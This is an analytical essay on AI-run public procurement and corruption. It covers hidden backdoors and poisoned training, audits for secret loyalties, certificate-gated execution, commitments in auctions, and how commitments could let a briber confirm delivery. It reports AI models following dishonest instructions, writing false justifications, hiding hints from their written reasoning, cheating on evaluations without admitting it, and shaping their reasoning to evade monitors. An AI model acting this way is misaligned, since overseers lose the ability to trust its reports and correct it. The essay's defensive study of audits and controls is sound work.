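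AI may also remove people who would have refused a bribe, and Transparency International's earlier essay warned that as software takes over decisions, fewer staff are left who might notice corruption and report it. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine. More than 80 percent cheated when they could give it a general goal instead of explicit rules. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also followed fully dishonest instructions more often than people did. A corrupt official could similarly tell an agent to "give proper weight to proven partners" without ever asking a colleague to favour B. Committing to specific scoring rules guards against this, since a vague goal would look innocent in any certificate.

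In Albania, practice lags far behind these ideas. An IT expert told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence of Diella, the AI minister, deciding anything on its own. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency said that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The government has never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

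Prime Minister Edi Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said losing bidders would be able to follow the process and check every page by hand. Such a check could reveal a missing document or a wrong sum. To find out whether a bribe offer had changed a score, a bidder would also need the exact model and instructions, and permission to run them again without the offer.

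## When the procedure is a neural network that no one can read

Suppose B bribed an engineer at the company that trained the city's model, and the engineer trained it to give B's repair plans one point more than they deserve. The city commits to the weights before the tender, the record of inputs is complete, and an auditor who reruns the scoring gets 38. The certificate proves that this network produced the award, even though the network was trained to favor B.

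If a bribed employee writes a line about regional service centres into the scoring instructions, somebody can read it and object, but a network's billions of weights contain no such line. Sceptics conclude that AI would suit corrupt officials very well, because they could hide a rigged choice behind a "fair algorithm". Human decisions also tend to involve many people, which limits what one dishonest person can do, whereas a single network might score every tender in the country. A certificate could even make a rigged award look more legitimate, since many people will take proof that the network ran correctly as proof that the award was fair.

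### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is behaviour that a trainer hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on held-back cases and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company can use a secret key to change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants. In the same way, B could pay whoever trained the tender-scoring model for help with the wording of each bid.

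"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" includes a construction that works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". The trainer adds a small routine that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest. For almost every input it is not, and the model answers as usual. If the signature is valid, the routine sets the answer. Only the holder of a secret key can make valid signatures, so a tester who submits inputs and looks at the answers has no realistic chance of finding one where the altered model differs from the original. This property is called black-box undetectability. It requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A tester who opens the model's file might still notice the signature check.

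White-box undetectability is much stronger. The tester gets the complete model and its training data, and still can't do noticeably better than guessing whether there is a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for simple networks with one hidden layer. For an input *x*, such a network computes many features of the form

cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*)),

where *g* is a list of random numbers and *b* a single one, and then weighs the features to reach a yes or a no. A dishonest trainer draws the lists *g* so that adding a secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Each feature then changes sign, and so does the answer. Without the key, the lists look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would mean solving certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

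In a tender, the auditor has one advantage over the bank, because she holds the bid that may contain the trigger. Changing a single character normally makes a signature invalid, so if she rewords B's bid in harmless ways and the score falls to 37 every time, she has grounds for suspicion. But models without a backdoor are also sensitive to wording, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make a trigger survive small changes.

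These results don't carry over directly to the large language model that scores the bids. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended them to networks with many layers. Their honest and tampered models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. Someone with the key can turn any input into a different one that the network treats as almost the same. The construction requires the network's first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers may not stretch or shrink distances much. Language models aren't built this way. An earlier construction does cover some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

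A briber's accomplice may also have less control than these proofs assume. He may be able to slip mislabelled examples into the training data but not change the weights directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor planted this way can't have cryptographic protection. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, an auditor with as many such examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. But the auditor needs many examples with and without the trigger, and after one tender she may have only B's bid.

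### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Training the model a little further on the city's own data can leave a backdoor intact. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and doesn't change at all under the usual kind of further training.

They also analysed smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to the input many times and averages the answers. Small triggers get lost in the noise. But the user has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can make the trigger larger. The trainer can also corrupt the answers for everything close to one chosen input, so that averaging still gives the corrupt answer.

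Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proposed a better way, which they compare to washing one's hands without checking for germs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 23 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks for 23 + 30 and 45 − 30 instead of asking for the sum directly. She gets 53 and 15, then asks for 53 + 15, which is 68. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. If she repeats this with many other random numbers and takes the most common result, that result is almost certainly right, even if the program always gets 23 + 45 wrong.

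This method requires a known relation between the right answers to different questions. The paper proves that versions of it work when the true answers lie close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. This assumption concerns only the true answers, so it doesn't limit how malicious the model can be. But nobody knows a formula that links the correct quality score of one repair plan to the correct scores of random others. For a tender, the nearest substitute is to have an independent model rewrite all three bids in its own words before they are scored. This would remove a trigger that depends on exact wording, but not one that depends on something B promises.

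### Searching for hidden loyalties

An auditor can also question the model and look for signs that it favours someone. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator then examined each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

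The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation. It did best, at 58.0 percent, when another model wrote many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read a model's internal numbers helped less. Success also depended on how the model was trained. The success rate averaged 51.3 percent for models that had read documents describing the behaviour and had weaker training against confessing, but 22.2 percent for models that had learned from sample conversations and had stronger training against confessing. An engineer who takes a bribe can choose this last combination, which was the hardest to investigate and for which no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

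Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a case closer to B's purchase. They gave models of three sizes a loyalty to one politician that appeared only with certain users. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 percent of similar conversations about other politicians. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured never discovered the loyalty with any of five standard questioning techniques, even when they knew what triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17 percent of attempts on one of the models and less often on the others.

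An auditor of the tender starts with better information, because only three companies can gain from the award and she knows which task a loyalty would affect. Swapping the bidders' names can reveal whether the model favors B's name, but it can't reveal a loyalty triggered by an unusual phrase that only B knows to use.

A newer method doesn't require the auditor to know the trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a small share of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour picks it up under this restriction, while one that doesn't makes little progress. They then divide the progress made under the restriction by the progress made in unrestricted training. One test used a Qwen model that sometimes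 pretends to have run computer code. With 5 percent of the numbers free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for this habit and zero for raging at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in the model.

The city could train three copies of its model, each on examples that favour a different bidder, and compare how fast they learn. If the copy trained to favour B learned much faster than the others, the city would have reason not to use the model. Kane and colleagues also distinguished five small models with planted behaviours from matching clean ones, which ten standard attacks had failed to do. They haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and the auditor still has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for.

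### Certifying the training

Since people can learn so little from a finished model, the city may prefer evidence of how it was trained. A certificate of training has the same form as a decision certificate, with the training data as *x*, the training program as *f* and the weights as *y*. An auditor can repeat the training, as *ReplayAudit* did step by step, or a protected processor can sign a record of it.

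The certificate must also cover the random numbers used in training. In the white-box construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers. The backdoor for deeper networks works the same way. A certificate that lists only the data and the program would therefore be accurate even though the model contained a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove they were properly drawn, or that several parties generate them together. A public randomness beacon would also work, provided that the trainer commits to the data and the program before the beacon publishes its value.

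Even then, the certificate shows only that the trainer followed the recipe. If the company also chose the data, someone has to read it. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random conversations from each set of training data. When 12.5 percent of the data had been planted to instill the loyalty, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were planted. At about 3 percent, one of the three highest-rated conversations was planted, which would still have been enough to start an investigation. A sample of 100 would probably miss a few hundred planted documents among millions, so the city should have a model read all the data. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to write training data that looks innocent to any reader.

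Few cities will train a large model from scratch, so they will inherit any biases in the model they start from. They can choose a model whose weights were public before they announced the tender. Nobody can have trained that model to favor B for this particular contract, though someone may have trained it to favor B in general.

### Whether written reasoning can stand in for the procedure

Most advanced language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an observer might read this text in place of the weights. The certificate can show that the model wrote the text, but not that the text explains the decision. If the model writes that B deserves 38 points because it guarantees repairs within a day, that looks like a reason a human evaluator would give, but the model may have arrived at the score some other way.

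In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and checked whether models that had used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded the models for wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications. If an offer of payment influenced a purchasing agent the way these hints influenced the models, the agent would usually not mention the offer in its reasoning.

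Zaman and Srivastava objected in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures. This makes the models look less deceptive, but it doesn't help an auditor who is searching the text for a bribe.

Newer models need less written reasoning. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). A model that can do this can presumably choose between 37 and 38 points without writing down why. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill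 and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a March 2026 study in which 13 models followed instructions to change their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words, in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9 percent of cases for reasoning of about a thousand tokens, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. AISI found that newer models still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests don't measure how often models do this unprompted. The city's committed instructions would show an instruction to leave something out of the reasoning, but they wouldn't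 show a habit of doing so that the model learned in training.

Asking the model afterwards what it did is not reliable either. In AISI tests from July 2026, all five leading models tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, often without reasoning about it in writing. When asked, they said what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

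A plausible explanation can mislead the reader. In one simulated security test, GPT-6.2 Astra checked GPT-6 Astra for violations. It missed 19 percent of them when given only the actions, and 51 percent when also given the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or explain the result, and that reading the reasoning helped in other tests.

The city should still keep the model's reasoning, because it can contain evidence that a decision wasn't clean. If the model writes that B's offer deserves a favour in return, the auditor needs little more evidence. She can also test whether a stated reason affected the score by deleting it from the reasoning and letting the model continue from there. If the score stays at 38 without the sentence about one-day repairs, that sentence probably wasn't the reason for the score. But reasoning that looks clean is only weak evidence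 of a clean decision.

### Letting the network propose and a readable rule decide

If nobody can read the network, the city can at least stop it from awarding contracts by itself. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) divides an agent's work among separate parts of a system.

1. The model proposes a complete plan, with the evidence, calculations and approvals that support it. For example, it proposes to award the contract to B at 4.4 million.
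2. A separate checker compares the plan with a written policy. It issues a certificate, rejects the plan, or passes it to a person or a stronger checker.
3. Only an executor can sign contracts or make payments, and it acts only on plans that have a certificate.
4. The system compares what actually happens with the certified plan. If they differ, it stops, reverses the action or calls a person.

If the checker certifies only permitted plans and the executor carries out only certified ones, every plan the executor starts is permitted, whether or not the model is honest. Step 4 extends this guarantee to what actually happens.

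The checker has to look at whole sequences of actions because permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose the city must hold a tender for any purchase above 200,000, and its agent buys brake parts from B in four orders of 60,000 each. Every order is below the limit, but together they come to 240,000. The checker can catch this only if it keeps a record of earlier orders.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues also show how to account for a checker's errors. Let *g* be the share of proposed plans that break the policy, *m* the share that are permitted but fail to get a certificate, and *u* the share that are forbidden but get one. The share that goes ahead is then 1 − *g* − *m* + *u*. If 10 of 100 plans are forbidden, and the checker fails to certify 5 permitted plans and certifies 1 forbidden one, then 86 plans go ahead, including the forbidden one. They present all this as a framework,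 not a finished system, and concede that if the policy is harmful, harmful actions will be certified.

A checker also needs facts that the agent can't invent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) takes its model from professions such as medicine, where a doctor may think what she likes but can prescribe a controlled drug only with a valid licence and a verified patient record. The agent tells a central hub what action it proposes, and the hub returns a random identifier and a list of required facts. The agent collects statements of these facts from independent sources and brings them to the hub. Each source signs its statement together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks every signature, identifier and expiry time, confirms that no required fact is missing, and applies a fixed rule. If the rule allows the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent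 a narrow permission to do so, and records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

Salfeld-Nebgen's examples cover software releases and prescriptions, with rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A rule for the city's contract could look like this:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == Action::"award_contract",
  resource
) when {
  context.bids_scored == context.bids_received &&
  context.winner_total > context.best_other_total &&
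  context.contract_price == context.winner_bid_price &&
  context.winner_convicted_of_fraud == false &&
  context.approvals >= 2
};
```

| Fact | Who could sign for it |
|---|---|
| Number of bids received | The public log that gave the bidders their receipts |
| Number of bids scored, and the totals | The protected machine that ran the scoring |
| Price in the winning bid | The office that opened the bids |
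| Price in the contract | The city's lawyers |
| Fraud convictions | The court register |
| Approvals | Each official, with his own key |

For the award to B, three bids came in and the machine scored all three. B's total of 9,118 hundredths of a point beats A's 9,107, both prices are 4.4 million, B has no convictions and two officials have approved, so the hub allows the award. If a clerk had held back C's bid after C received its receipt, the first line of the rule would have failed. If an official had raised the price after the award, the third line would have failed. A's director can read the rule without knowing anything about neural networks. If the bids must stay secret, the city can prove in zero knowledge that the award meets the rule.

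The rule is only as reliable as the sources that sign the facts. A bribed clerk at the court register could hide a conviction. A conviction could also come between the check and the award, so the statements expire after a short time. Salfeld-Nebgen adds that an agent can still pursue a bad aim through a series of steps that are each allowed.

### What remains with the network

The rule takes B's total as given, including the network's 38 quality points. If the network had given 37, B would have had 9,018 hundredths, and the rule would have blocked an award to B and allowed one to A. The rule limits what a corrupt network can do, but such a network could still make B win this contest by adding one point to its quality score.

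The city can rely less on the network by splitting the quality score into specific criteria. Instead of giving 40 points for "the quality of the repair plan", the council could give 10 points for guaranteed repairs within a day, 8 for a service centre within five kilometres of the depot, and so on, leaving only 10 points to general judgement. For most points, the network would then only have to quote the relevant sentence from the bid, and readable code would award the points. An auditor can check a quotation against the bid in a minute. If someone bribed the council's staff to include the service centre criterion, A's director could see it and challenge it before the deadline. The drawback is that bidders will tailor their bids to the checklist, and the city can't reward a good idea that isn't on it.

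Ten points of judgement would still be enough to reverse a lead of 0.11. The council could therefore decide in advance to draw lots with the public beacon whenever the two best bids are less than one point apart. With 37 quality points B trails A by 0.89, and with 38 it leads by 0.11. Both cases go to the draw, so the corrupt point gains B nothing. Two corrupt points would put B 1.11 ahead and win it the contract, so the council has to make the margin wider than any bias it fears. But a wider margin sends more honest winners to the draw. Even with a one-point margin, A would get the contract only half the time, when it should have won by 0.89 points. The council could have a panel of people decide close contests instead, but then B would only have to come within a point of A and bribe the panel.

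## How certificates change bargaining and how they can serve a briber

Preparing a serious bid for a fleet of buses takes months of work. If A suspects that B has already secured the contract with a bribe, it won't bid, and the city will end up with fewer offers and a higher price. Promising a fair contest won't reassure A, because a corrupt city would make the same promise. If the city commits to its procedure and to issuing a certificate for the award, A knows before it starts work that it can check whether the city kept its word. So a certificate can give bidders reason to believe the city's promises, as well as expose misconduct afterwards.

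### The Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden and visible programs

Game theorists study such promises with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two cities let AI agents run their bus workshops, and each workshop has a spare part that the other needs. A city that sends its part loses 1, and the city that receives it gains 3. The agents decide at the same moment and never deal with each other again. The table shows the first city's gain, then the second's.

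| | Second city sends | Second city keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First city sends | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First city keeps | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If neither agent can see how the other decides, each gains 1 by keeping its part, whatever the other does. So both keep their parts and both cities get 0, although each could have had 2. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because an agent that has promised to send its part still gains 1 by keeping it.

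Suppose each city submits a program that can read the other program's text before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise refuses. If both cities submit this program, each gets 2. If one city submits anything else, the other city keeps its part, and the city that switched gets at most 0. Tennenholtz calls a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing only its own program.

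He also proved a general result for any number of players. A player's threat point is the most it can get when all the others try to minimize its payoff. Any combination of actions, including random ones, that gives every player at least its threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. Each city's threat point is 0, since the other can always keep its part. So one equilibrium is a lopsided deal in which the first city always sends and the second sends half the time, which gives them 0.5 and 2.5 on average. Two programs that always keep their parts are also in equilibrium. Visible programs therefore make a good deal possible, but the cities still have to agree on one.

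The proof assumes that everyone writes in one agreed language, that every program stops with a decision, and that a computer runs exactly the submitted texts. In practice, a certificate has to supply evidence for the last assumption. Comparing texts is also fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a single comment to one copy of the code stops the other copy from cooperating with it.

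*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the comparison with a proof. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit such a program, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. When two of them meet, each one's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that both cooperate. The theorem says that if one can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", then *S* itself is provable. Here *S* is the statement "both programs cooperate". If *S* were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make *S* true. By the theorem, *S* is therefore provable.

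The programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) run each other instead. One of them cooperates with a small probability, say 10 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Without the random cooperation, the chain of simulations would never end. With it, the chain is ten programs long on average. A city that always kept its part would gain only 0.3 on average against this program, compared with 2 for cooperating. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit.

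Language models can also read other programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. In separate games, agents told to use their code to deceive opponents scored barely higher than those opponents. These were short Python programs, and nobody can read a purchasing model's weights in this way. But the model could write a short program for a single deal, and the city could commit to that program.

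### How much has to be visible

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that see only part of each other. It proves that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game with hidden programs. The theorem covers equilibria in which players don't pick their programs at random. If a city publishes its agent's name and maker but can secretly rewrite the instructions, the other city has learned nothing it can rely on.

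They also simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. In one set of runs, programs cooperated only when they were at least 80 percent confident in their opponent. No programs cooperated when the available information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about which program they faced, but all of them did at 48 percent. The exact threshold depends on these eight simple programs, but the jump suggests that a partial certificate might have no effect until it reveals enough information.

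Duclaux and colleagues worried about this kind of cooperation because it can also be collusion. If A's and B's bidding agents can read each other's programs, each can commit to a high price on condition that the other does the same, and the companies can form a cartel without meeting. The city should therefore let the bidders see its procedure but try to keep their procedures hidden from one another.

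### Sellers who invent bids

An auctioneer whose procedure nobody can check has a similar problem. Suppose the city sells a retired bus in a sealed second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Your best bid is exactly what the bus is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) gives an example in which one buyer values the item at 5 and the other at 10. The winner should pay 5, but the seller can charge 9 by pretending that somebody else bid 9, and the winner can't tell because he has seen only his own bid.

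Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. They say that the winner's experience has an "innocent explanation". They call an auction credible if the seller does at least as well by following the rules as by any cheating that leaves every bidder with such an explanation.

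Under standard assumptions, including that bidders' valuations are private and independent and that only the winner pays, they proved that a revenue-maximising auction can have only two of the three properties in this table.

| Auction | One sealed round | Honest bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

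In a first-price auction the winner pays his own bid, so the seller can't inflate the price. In an ascending auction, a seller who invents a bid risks driving away the last real bidder. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that even the sealed first-price auction stops being credible if the seller has private information about her own costs, while an ascending auction can still work.

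Bidders respond to the risk that the seller will cheat. In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2021) ran laboratory auctions in which a person played the seller and could cheat. Most bids fell between the levels theory predicts for first-price and second-price auctions, so bidders protected themselves by lowering their bids, but by less than they would have if they had expected to pay their full bids.

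Ferreira and Weinberg use commitments to restore credibility. Each bidder sends the city a commitment to a bid, and the bidders open their commitments only after the city has forwarded all of them to everyone. This stops the city from inventing a bid of 9 after seeing the 10, but it can still commit to fake bids of 7, 9, 11 and 13 beforehand and open only the ones that suit it. If the real bids are 5 and 10, the city opens 7 and 9, leaves the other two closed, and sells the bus for 9.

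Ferreira and Weinberg therefore make anyone who leaves a bid closed pay a fine to the winner. With a fine of 3 per bid, the city would pay 6 to gain 4. They proved that a large enough fine exists if very high valuations are sufficiently rare, but that for some other distributions of valuations no fine is enough.

*Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) extends this to sales of several items. Bidders pay deposits to cover the fines, and a public ledger stops the seller from showing different bidders different lists. Selling several items creates new ways to cheat. For example, a seller with three buses can announce four and have a fake bid win the one that doesn't exist. Ganesh and Zhang prove that the deposits needed for a single item are still large enough for many such sales.

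Another solution is to remove the motive. Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, considered markets where AI agents buy computing services. If the operator doesn't receive the payments, it has no reason to raise them, but even a small stake in a company that receives them can bring the motive back. In their calculations, fake bids raised the operator's revenue by 0.9 to 2.2 percent of the total value the market was expected to create.

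### Trust in the mechanism and in the surrounding facts

When Lovén and colleagues removed the step that compared bidders with an agreed list, their checks accepted a fake bidder. Cryptography can prove that nobody changed a bid, but people have to confirm by other means that the bidder exists. An observer therefore has to trust both the checking mechanism and the surrounding facts that make its result meaningful. People can inspect and test the mechanism, but for the surrounding facts they rely on registers, courts, reputations and common sense, and can rarely be as sure.

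Suppose C is a shell company that B controls. C's low bid reduced A's price points slightly more than it reduced B's, and without it A would have won the contract. The hashes match, the procedure ran correctly, and all three bids came from registered companies. Only an investigator who looks into C's ownership will discover that C wasn't an independent bidder.

Two failures in cryptocurrency show the difference on a larger scale. In 2016 attackers exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about $50 million. That was a fault in the mechanism, and a mathematical proof of the program's correctness might have prevented it. In 2022 TerraUSD, a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, collapsed together with its sister currency Luna, and about $45 billion of market value disappeared within a week. The code did what its designers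 had written, but the currency's value depended on people's confidence in it, which no proof about the code could guarantee.

### When one AI has to check another

Each workshop agent needs to know what the other will do, which is harder to check than a single computation. A certificate can show that a known program produced a particular message, but it can't show that the program's owner isn't running another one elsewhere. For example, the first city could run the agreed agent on one machine while a second agent sells the promised part to someone else.

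One idea is to make the other side use all its spare computing power on puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check, leaving none for a secret program. This requires a reliable count of that side's machines, and it fails if that side has found a faster way to solve the puzzles. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing a copy of the other agent doesn't help if the agent can tell the tests from real cases. Evidence about today's program also doesn't stop its owner from running a different one tomorrow.

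The two sides can instead build a third program together on neutral ground and give it control of whatever the deal concerns. In a complex deal, the more skilled side might hide a function in the program, as Bostrom and Shulman warned, but the program for a simple exchange can be very short. For example, both cities put their spare parts in a warehouse, and the program releases both parts or neither. Nobody needs to know how either agent makes decisions, and the check happens before anyone can lose anything. An audit after the exchange helps only if somebody can still punish the cheat.

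*Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras) describes something similar for AI agents that can't read each other. All agents act through a shared wrapper that binds them to their declared choices. A computer has checked proofs about the wrapper, so nobody has to prove anything about the agents. But someone still has to ensure no agent can act outside the wrapper.

### A receipt for the briber

A bribe is also a deal between parties who have reason to distrust each other, and no court will enforce it. Suppose B offers an official 50,000 to write scoring instructions that favour its repair plan. If B pays first, the official can keep the money and write honest instructions, and if the official writes the favourable instructions first, B can refuse to pay. The two cities with hidden programs had the same problem, but here the public benefits from the distrust.

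Winning the contract is only weak evidence that the official delivered. Suppose B would win half the time without his help and 70 percent of the time with it, and at first thinks he is equally likely to deliver or cheat. After a win, the probability that he delivered is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25), or about 58 percent, so B may have paid 50,000 for a contract it would have won anyway.

A certificate can remove this doubt even before the tender. Once the city has published the commitment to its instructions, the official who wrote them can privately show B the text and the random number used to make the commitment. If they match the commitment, B has proof that the instructions it paid for are in force. The commitment also protects both B and A from a late change to the instructions.

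B and the official don't have to trust each other over the payment, because they can lock the 50,000 in a program on a blockchain. The program pays the official if the city later opens its commitment and the text contains the agreed sentence. Otherwise it returns the money to B.

A digital agent can also be a more dependable accomplice than a person. If B has tested its offer on a copy of the agent, the commitment assures B that the same agent will decide the tender. A human official might have second thoughts or go to the police, but the committed program will run as it did in B's tests, except for any differences caused by a new random seed.

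The theorem by Duclaux and colleagues suggests a defence. If the official can change what he does without changing what B sees, B can no longer make the payment depend on delivery, and the deal should fail.

### Why elections use secret ballots

Elections rely on this defence. Until 1872, British voters declared their choices in public, so anyone who had bought a vote could see whether he got it. With a secret ballot, a voter can take the money and vote as she likes, so there is little reason to buy votes. Threats are much less effective for the same reason.

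Ballot secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could choose to prove how they voted, a buyer would pay only for votes with proof, and an employer could ask why an employee refused to provide it. Even photographs of marked ballots can serve as proof, so some places ban taking them.

Cryptographers call a voting system receipt-free if a voter can't prove to anyone how she voted, even if she wants to. Ordinary privacy is weaker, because it only prevents others from finding out without her help. Suppose an online system publishes a list of encrypted votes so that each voter can check that hers is on it. The encryption mixes her vote with a random number. If she knows that number, she can give it to a buyer, who uses it to encrypt his candidate's name and looks for the result on the list. The information that lets her check on the election office also lets her sell her vote. To prevent this, the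 office can mix in a second random number that she never learns, though it then has to convince her that it hasn't changed her vote.

Coercion resistance is a stronger requirement because it also covers someone who gives orders in advance, such as to stay at home or to hand over a voting password. A system resists coercion if the voter can appear to obey and still vote as she wants. In some designs, she can give the coercer a made-up password and vote with the real one later, as long as she gets a moment alone. A vote cast with the false password looks normal, but the count secretly leaves it out.

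These aims conflict with the full transparency of a public decision certificate, because a briber can check the certificate as well as anyone else. Elections can avoid much of the conflict because the public needs to know only the totals. A tender has a single result, and the city can't keep it secret because everyone will see who delivers the buses. The city can hide only how each person contributed to the decision.

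Auctions face the same conflict. Akbarpour and Li mention that art auctions usually announce the price but not the winner. One reason given is that hiding the winner's identity tempts bidders who have agreed not to compete to break their agreement. But this secrecy also makes cheating easier for the auctioneer, because each losing bidder may believe that one of the others made the second-highest bid.

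### What the city can hide, and what that costs

Suppose five officials each write a set of scoring instructions, the model scores the bids under each set, and the city uses the average. Bidder B gets 37, 38, 36, 39 and 40 points, so its average is 38. If the city publishes every set with its author's name, B can check whether the official it bribed wrote instructions that favored it.

The city can publish only the average, with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from five sets of instructions committed to in advance. B then can't tell who gave it 40 points, unless the average is 40, the maximum, which means everyone did. But the public can no longer notice an official whose instructions favour B year after year. The officials also mustn't be able to open their own commitments for B, so a protected machine should add the random numbers and never show them to the officials, much as the election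 office adds a number that the voter doesn't learn.

An auditor can still look for such an official if the city gives her a proof that convinces nobody else. To show her that the third official's instructions gave B 36 points, the city proves the statement "either these instructions gave B 36 points, or whoever made this proof has the auditor's secret key". She knows she didn't make the proof and nobody else has her key, so she concludes that the score is right. If someone passes the proof to B, it won't convince B, because the auditor could have used her key to make such a proof for a false score. Cryptographers call this a designated-verifier proof.

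But everyone else has to trust the auditor, and B can try to bribe her too. Hardware attestation can also undo the protection. Suppose a corrupt auditor keeps her key in a protected processor whose program can check proofs but can't make them. If the processor signs a statement confirming this, B knows that any proof the processor accepted is genuine.

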